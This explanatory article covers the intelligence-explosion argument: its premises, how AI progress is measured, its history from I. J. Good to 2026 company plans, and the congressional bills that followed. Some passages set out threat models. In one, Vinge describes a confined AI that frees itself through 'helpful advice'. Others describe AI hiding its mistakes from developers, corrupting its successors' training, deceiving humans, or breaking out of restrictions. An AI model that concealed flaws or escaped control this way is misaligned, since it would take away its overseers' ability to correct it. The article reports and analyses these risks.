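# The intelligence explosion: the argument, its premises and its place in claims of existential risk from AI

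## The argument, its premises and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that fits years of progress into months or less. Research produces better AI systems, and research is a kind of thinking. If AI systems become good at that kind of thinking, they can help build better AI systems, which will be even better at that research.

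The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and later on early computers, named the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers, including Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, leave out that condition when they quote the sentence. Good was in favour of building such a machine, and his paper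 opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

Most of what later writers have disputed is Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not add up to much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but capability never rises more than about 21% above that of the first machine.

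Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, illustrated the point with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a manageable pace, and if it is far above one, the pile explodes. The corresponding outcomes for AI are a "fizzle", a "combustion" in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and an intelligence explosion. Good's argument here assumes that a given gain in intelligence lets a system design successors with an equal gain, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute the same sentence of Good's on economic grounds, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another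 input to research runs short.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises to reach an explosion and two more to reach the claim that the explosion endangers humanity's future.

1. AI will match the best people at designing AI.
2. That ability feeds into the next system: developers put it to work on the successor, and the successor is better for it.
3. The gains outrun the growing difficulty of research.
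4. No other input holds the loop back, such as computing power, data, human judgement or sheer waiting time.
5. The gains carry over quickly from AI research into abilities that give power in the world.
6. The resulting systems, or the people who command them, cannot be reliably controlled or corrected in time.

If premises 1 to 4 all hold, they imply only that AI progress speeds up enormously, which could lead to early cures for diseases as easily as to disaster. The argument needs premises 5 and 6 to get from an explosion to an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Someone who rejects premise 3 may still fear AI, since slow progress could also end in systems that nobody controls.

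Good did not have to argue for premise 5, because his machine surpasses people at everything by definition, so its successors start out with every kind of ability. Present-day versions of the argument begin with something much weaker, an AI that is good at AI research. This makes premise 1 easier to believe, but premise 5 then needs its own support. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while broad ones improve slowly. That would be a kind of explosion, but it would not by itself produce superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task.

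Premise 6 covers two fears. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The first is that people stop taking part in AI research, lose the expertise to spot what is going wrong, and end up with AI systems that act against human interests and corrupt the training of their successors. The second is that the systems obey a government or company that can suddenly out-think all its rivals, and so has little reason to respect the checks that used to restrain it.

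### What "AI improving AI" means in practice

A current AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and have the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other material. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. In post-training, the network then attempts tasks, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to good results. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Engineers then add ordinary software, known as a scaffold or harness, that lets the network run programs, look things up and keep working on long tasks.

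The ingredients are computing power (specialised chips, usually many thousands working together), data, algorithms and the labour of researchers. "Algorithms" here means the design of the network and the method for training it. Better algorithms increase algorithmic efficiency, which means that less computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

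Researchers find better recipes for training models mostly by trial and error, because theory is a poor guide to which changes will help. They train smaller models, compare the results and apply the promising changes to larger ones. These experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments.

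An AI system that "improves AI" does fairly ordinary tasks, such as writing training code, proposing changes to the training recipe, running experiments, reading the results, or making practice problems for the next model to learn from. Modest examples date back to at least 2016. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a system from that year that found better procedures for adjusting a network's weights, and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time. An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to train the next model, and if it also reduces the compute needed to run models, the same chips can run more copies of the AI doing the research.

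Recursive self-improvement is the general name for this process, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where they do none, and loops that explode, only speed up progress by some multiple, or peter out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement "has started". When AI does only part of the work, a common measure is uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it.

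Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the far more extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. It is a feature of certain equations, and reality would depart from them before capabilities became infinite. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely to mean years of progress in months or less, which is also its meaning in most public argument.

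### Loops through software, chip design and chip production

The loop can run through different parts of the business of making AI, and the parts move at very different speeds.

The quickest feedback loop is in software. AI finds a better algorithm, training method or set of training data, developers use it, and the improved system can resume research almost immediately on existing chips. The pace varies, though. Ord thinks a system could redesign its own scaffold in seconds, whereas a better pretraining method takes months to produce results, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more.

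AI can also design better chips for existing factories to make. The design work might go very fast, but somebody then has to manufacture the chips, install them and train a model on them before the loop is complete. The loop through chip production, in which AI improves the factories' machines, materials and processes, is slower still. Ord's slowest example, which he thinks would take decades, is designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method factories use to print the finest circuits on today's chips.

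Generation time is the time it takes to go from one AI system to its improved successor, and Ord argues that it affects how explosive the growth can be more than any other factor. Generation time also explains why recent work concentrates on the software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms, data and training methods, without more or better chips. Chan and colleagues give as one of their reasons that software can improve without the years of manufacturing and construction that hardware gains require.

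The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good. Ord thinks an AI that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold, without changing the network inside, would probably find some improvements and then run out. The slower loops can supply further improvements if the fast ones run out. There is also a loop through money, already operating, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more chips.

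### Whether, when, how fast and how suddenly

Disputes about the intelligence explosion often conflate the question of when AI will be able to do AI research with the question of whether progress would then accelerate under its own power. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that mistake neither supports nor undermines his conditional claim that an explosion would follow if such a machine were built.

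In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled the loop for several years, took it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence that progress would accelerate afterwards (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort unless experiments become the limit, and more effort produces more capable AI. He distinguished the two conclusions because the new evidence was mostly about the first step, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit research effort later.

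Premise 3 concerns the returns to research effort, written *r* in this literature, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research, and if nothing else gets in the way, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Knowing when automated researchers will arrive therefore doesn't settle whether progress would then speed up.

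Takeoff is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The speed of a takeoff, meaning how long it takes, is also distinct from its suddenness, meaning whether AI's abilities jump or climb gradually. In Yudkowsky's "combustion" scenario, growth in the world economy rises smoothly until the economy is doubling every month to a year, on figures he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. That would be extremely fast but not sudden. Yudkowsky distinguishes this scenario from an intelligence explosion because it models an economy full of human-equivalent workers and doesn't include minds smarter than any human. Conversely, a single discovery might raise AI's abilities overnight and lead to no further gains.

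### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

Claims about how fast intelligence would grow assume that it can be measured, and the argument is weaker here than its graphs suggest. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some define it as the range of things a system can do, others as how efficiently it learns to do new ones. Ord raises another problem, which he thinks people notice much less. Even if everyone agreed on how to *rank* AI systems from least to most intelligent, that would not settle what numbers to give them.

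His example is chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings determines the odds of a win. On the usual scale, leaving draws aside, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every four years. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing in chess makes one of them the real one, so the question of whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially may have no answer.

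The same holds for AI in general, which makes it hard to say whether progress is accelerating, because a curve that bends upwards on one reasonable scale can bend downwards on another. The strictest sort of explosion, in which a quantity grows without limit as a certain date approaches, would appear on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, because the quantity's logarithm would also grow without limit. Milder acceleration can disappear on a logarithmic scale.

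Many modellers avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which has natural units. Ord remarks that this changes the subject somewhat, because they are then modelling an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers rises rapidly and modellers don't need to specify how intelligent each one is.

METR's time horizon, one of two measures of capability that come up often in the debate, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and takes the time at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,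 report for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A horizon of ten hours would not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do any job that would take a person that long. Ord compares the measure to an engineer's mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

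The other is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. Its statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues (2025) worked out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and they proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, fixed them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version with its own benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

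Comparing the two measures raises the chess problem again. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. By that conversion, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. If capability is redefined as its own square, the first figure doubles and the second halves, so the product stays the same. This partly avoids the problem of choosing units for intelligence, because people who use different units can get the same result from a test for self-sustaining acceleration.

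## How the argument became central to existential-risk claims, 1965 to 2026

Good had described the intelligence explosion six years before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it would "clearly occur" and might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. The important thing, he thought, was therefore to give them "the aim of serving human beings". The danger was part of the idea from the start, though Good gave it only a sentence or two.

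Good's wartime codebreaking included work with Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests a link between that experience and the hopeful tone of the 1965 paper. Machines had helped to defeat one mortal threat, and Good thought that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war called for better thinking than people could manage alone. Much of the paper is about how to build an ultraintelligent machine, using a theory adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's account of how brain cells work together. Shortly afterwards Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew.

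Good later changed his mind. In an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998, he wrote that he now suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction, and that international competition would make this impossible to prevent. His assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat about the change after Good died in 2009. By then other people had been arguing for years that such machines were dangerous, without knowing that Good had come to agree.

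### Vinge's warning and the hopeful versions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did most to turn the intelligence explosion into a warning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", a word that the mathematician John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of minds greater than ours, after which he thought nobody could usefully predict anything.

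Vinge thought Good had seen the runaway but had not followed up "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of keeping it safe and rejected both. The first was to lock it up and let out only its advice. Vinge argued that a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, within a few years of the prisoner's time, find some "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. The second was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

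Vinge used competition again to argue that nobody could stop the Singularity if it was possible at all. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This argument has lasted at least as well as the rest of the essay, and people who started AI companies later reasoned the same way.

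Vinge thought that human extinction was possible, but also that people could still influence how an intelligence explosion began. He urged more work on a gentler route, in which computers and networks extend human intelligence instead of replacing it. He also described how he might be wrong. Hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design, leaving machines that were powerful but did not set off an intelligence explosion.

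Other writers expected much the same future and welcomed it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would surpass humans, and he saw them as humanity's children, who would inherit the world as children normally do. He expected supercomputers with human-level intelligence by 2010. Ten years later he moved his forecast for human-level AI to 2040 and predicted intelligence far beyond human level by 2050.

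The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the hopeful version to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, by which time people would have merged with their machines. He got these dates by extending long-running trends in computing, so his forecast depends much less on Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were using "singularity" for incompatible ideas. If Kurzweil's trends simply continue through the arrival of self-improving AI, there is no sudden upswing of the kind Good expected, and the future isn't unpredictable in the way Vinge claimed.

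### Yudkowsky's seed AI and the founding of MIRI

Yudkowsky took up Vinge's idea of the singularity as a teenager and at first wanted to bring it about as soon as possible. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start well below human ability in most respects but could improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own code. Unlike Good's machine, a seed AI needed only to be good enough at this one task to start the process, which made the explosion look like something a small team could set off.

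In those years Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so building one quickly would be humane. In the early 2000s he abandoned this view. He came to think that an extremely intelligent mind could have almost any goal, and that its makers would have to get the goal right before the self-improvement began. The institute still believed in the intelligence explosion, but it stopped trying to cause one and began studying how anyone could survive it.

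The Singularity Institute remained small, but from 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, whose speakers included both hopeful and fearful believers in the singularity. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, used the 2010 meeting to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. In early 2013, after selling the conference, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

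By then, academic philosophers were taking the argument seriously. In 2010 Chalmers set it out in numbered premises in a journal article that drew many replies. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume edited by Amnon Eden and three others and published by Springer (the printed edition is usually dated 2013), included both believers and sceptics and followed many of the chapters with a critical response. In it, researchers from Yudkowsky's institute argued that an intelligence explosion was plausible and dangerous by default, while Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, contributed a chapter called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The book gave people an academic literature on the subject to cite and criticise, though it did not settle the dispute.

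### The reception of *Superintelligence*

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached far more people with *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a rapid takeoff could leave the first superintelligent system in a position to decide humanity's future. The book became a bestseller and was recommended by Bill Gates and by Elon Musk, who added that August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of Bostrom in the *New Yorker* that appeared in November 2015, ran under a line about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction", almost exactly the two outcomes Good had named in 1959.

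Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a survey published in 2017, researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely it was that the intelligence-explosion argument was "broadly correct". Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, and the rest put it at about even. So the argument was becoming central to claims about existential risk while most people in the field did not accept it. The field had hardly dismissed it, though, since half of those surveyed gave it at least even odds.

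Donors responded quickly. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The foundation Open Philanthropy added more than $1 million to the same programme. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, had published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 explaining why he would not recommend it to donors, but by 2016 he was making risks from advanced AI one of the foundation's priorities. Bostrom's book was only part of the reason, since AI had also improved a good deal since 2012, but it gave donors a respectable statement of the problem from outside the organisation asking for the money.

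*Superintelligence* also influenced people who then started AI companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be kept from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This was Vinge's argument from competition, with the added conclusion that people worried about AI should compete to build it. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI risk for years, led its first large investment round.

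### Why not fix problems as they appear?

The intelligence explosion became so important to the case for existential risk because it answered the most natural objection, which is that people can make AI safe in the same way as other technologies. They usually do this by using a technology, watching it fail and correcting it. Engineers learned a great deal about boilers and aeroplanes from the ones that blew up or crashed.

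People can learn from an AI system's failures only if they survive the early ones and have time to fix the problems before the next version arrives. Suppose a system about as capable as a junior programmer tends to hide its mistakes. That is a nuisance its developers could study for a year or two. But if its successors are far more capable than any person within a few months, they might have the same tendency and be able to conceal it from everyone before the developers have had time to study it. Vinge imagined such a jump surprising even the researchers, who would protest that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

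The same reasoning was a reason to fund safety research in 2005 or 2015, when no AI system was remotely dangerous. If the warning signs would come too late, the work had to begin before they appeared. Chan and colleagues apply this reasoning to government. They argue that progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking and that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so officials need to prepare them beforehand and bring them into force as evidence comes in.

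The argument is much weaker if takeoff is slow, and from about 2016 safety researchers increasingly gave other reasons for concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as a system finding an unintended way to score well. Christiano expected a fairly gradual takeoff, but his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* described how people might still lose control by handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people want. Others worried that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, or that governments and companies might use it to seize power. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not mention an intelligence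 explosion, and people with quite different fears could sign it. In 2025 *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small steps alone.

These arguments left the intelligence explosion as one of several routes to catastrophe. An explosion can also make the other routes more dangerous by leaving less time to respond. Christiano grew more worried about the near future. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he wrote in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

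### Automated AI research becomes a company goal

The intelligence explosion became central to existential-risk claims again in the 2020s because companies set out to automate the research it depends on. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on AI safety. By 2026 companies aimed to automate AI research in general. Clark's *Automating AI Research* collected their stated aims. OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Anthropic was publishing work on automated safety researchers, and Google DeepMind, the most cautious of the three, said that automating such research "should be done when feasible". A startup named Recursive Superintelligence had raised $500 million to automate AI research. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder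 of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

These projects differ greatly from the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2000, a single program that would rewrite itself. The companies use large numbers of AI agents to do ordinary research tasks on expensive chips, under human direction. This makes the start of the loop more plausible, but it also makes the loop depend on things that Yudkowsky's plan largely ignored, such as the supply of computing power.

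In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, made the best-known forecast. He gave a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day, would be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% for 2027. He said he had reached this view reluctantly, from public evidence.

Clark's reasoning is that most AI research is patient engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. He cites tests in which AI had become very good at such work. In one, which involved making the training of a small language model run faster, Anthropic's best model achieved a speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. Clark saw little sign that AI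 could yet produce radically new ideas, so he thought automated research was less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He said that if it has not arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that human invention must fix.

The forecast does not predict a runaway, though Clark expected enormous consequences and was both hopeful and afraid. He feared, among other things, that small errors would accumulate. If errors compound, a method for keeping AI systems safe that is 99.9% accurate for each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% accurate after 500.

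In the same week, Anthropic used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the research agenda of its new institute, which Clark heads. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that the term had long been confined to AI safety circles and that publishing the agenda helped Anthropic's image as the responsible company. One question in the agenda is how to run a "fire drill" for an explosion, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions. Clark told Axios that rivals might need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but he talked as readily about cures for diseases and how institutions would cope with sudden abundance. By July, Altman and Musk were both saying that the singularity had arrived, though neither meant it as a reason to stop developing AI.

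### From warnings to bills in Congress

According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the White House's national security memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act already treated automated AI research as a key concern. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

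The warning by Chan and colleagues followed in September. The argument was not new, but twelve years earlier its best-known advocate had been a philosopher. Chan's co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the foundational work on neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Clark. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) described the paper as a warning from some of the world's foremost researchers, but noted that they considered an explosion far from certain.

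Members of Congress responded with proposals that varied widely in strictness. The mildest, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the government's standards agency, track how far AI is improving AI. It came from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

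Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September and which has not become law. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition is considerably looser than the usual one, since it covers AI that only equals people. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

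The sponsors' main public argument for the bill concerned dangers other than an intelligence explosion. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, focused on recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their restrictions and on the danger of engineered viruses. The bill covers self-improvement in its list of "precursor" traits, which it would also forbid. Among these traits, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions an AI's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach". The day before the unveiling, President Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins",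 treating it as a prize.

Casar soon made self-improvement the main target. In early November, the day after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill.

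That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article opposing the bill. The first trait the bill forbids is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason argues that, by their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that AI companies already use. The drafters of a narrower bill would have to choose between the broad and the strict meaning of the term. A ban on the broad one would forbid the ordinary working methods of every leading AI company, while a ban on fully automated research would apply to something that Clark thought more likely than not by the end of 2028.

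## The case for a sudden takeoff by a single system

The bills in Congress deal with research spread across several large companies. Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined a faster and more concentrated process, in which one project takes an AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months, while everyone else is still working on ordinary systems. Yudkowsky gave many of his reasons in 2008, in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts along with a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their slang for the takeoff.

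Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

### What evolution suggests about building better minds

Yudkowsky starts from natural selection, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. It keeps small random changes that help, without any understanding of what it is changing. If better brains became steeply harder to find as brains improved, progress towards humans should have slowed. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

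At least up to the human level, modest changes to the brain seem to have produced very large gains in ability. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its overall anatomy is much like a chimpanzee's. Yet humans do science, which no number of chimpanzees working together could do.

Yudkowsky sees no reason why improving intelligence should get harder just above the human level. He argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilisation, because if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, civilisation would have started with that smaller change. He also thinks human minds have obvious flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson replied that noticing a flaw is very different from knowing how to do better, since he can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how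 to make a car.

The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky grants that the time since humans and chimpanzees separated leaves room for many adaptations rather than one decisive change. Hanson thinks the main human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate discoveries and pass them on, which helps a species little below some threshold and a great deal above it. If he is right, the jump came from crossing that threshold once, and an AI that learns from human writing starts out past it.

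### Rewriting the thing that does the rewriting

Throughout that history, the process doing the improving hardly changed. Natural selection produced brains, but its products rarely improved natural selection itself, though the invention of sex was one exception. People then invented writing and science using the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that worked on its own design would be the first improver to improve every level of itself, including the underlying system that does its thinking.

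Yudkowsky gives the example of asking an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is like any other programming problem, except that the AI itself uses the old method. If it finds a better one, it can install it and return to work with a better memory. He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, and the total grows linearly. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky doubts that any equation this simple could describe a self-improving AI, but he thinks an AI that uses each improvement to help make the next should produce much steeper growth than people have achieved with fixed brains.

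His 2013 report calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI invests computing power or better algorithms in mental work, and that work produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. The returns can easily be too low to sustain further improvement. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it speeds up only once. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, but it made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving.

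Yudkowsky therefore expects either a "bottleneck" or a "breakthrough". A weak system stalls unless people keep improving it, and a system strong enough to keep finding improvements takes off. Moderate, steady progress would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he considers unlikely. This is one of the more doubtful steps in the argument. Hanson pointed out that real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that together they have usually produced exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. It is easy to derive an explosion by considering only two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out everything that slows them down.

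The speed of a breakthrough also depends on how long each generation takes. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's growth could resemble the faster case, because the AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

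### Speed, copies and spare hardware

Yudkowsky answered the objection that a week is absurdly short for a takeoff by comparing the speeds of neurons and processors. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed two billion steps a second. Such a processor can carry out about a million billion sequential steps in a week, so a week might be a long time for a mind that used them well.

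Software can also be copied, so a project with twice the money can run twice as many instances of the same program, each as skilled as the original. Yudkowsky considers this the least of an AI's advantages. He ranks the size and speed of minds above their number, and the quality of their design above all three, on the grounds that no number of chimpanzees adds up to a human.

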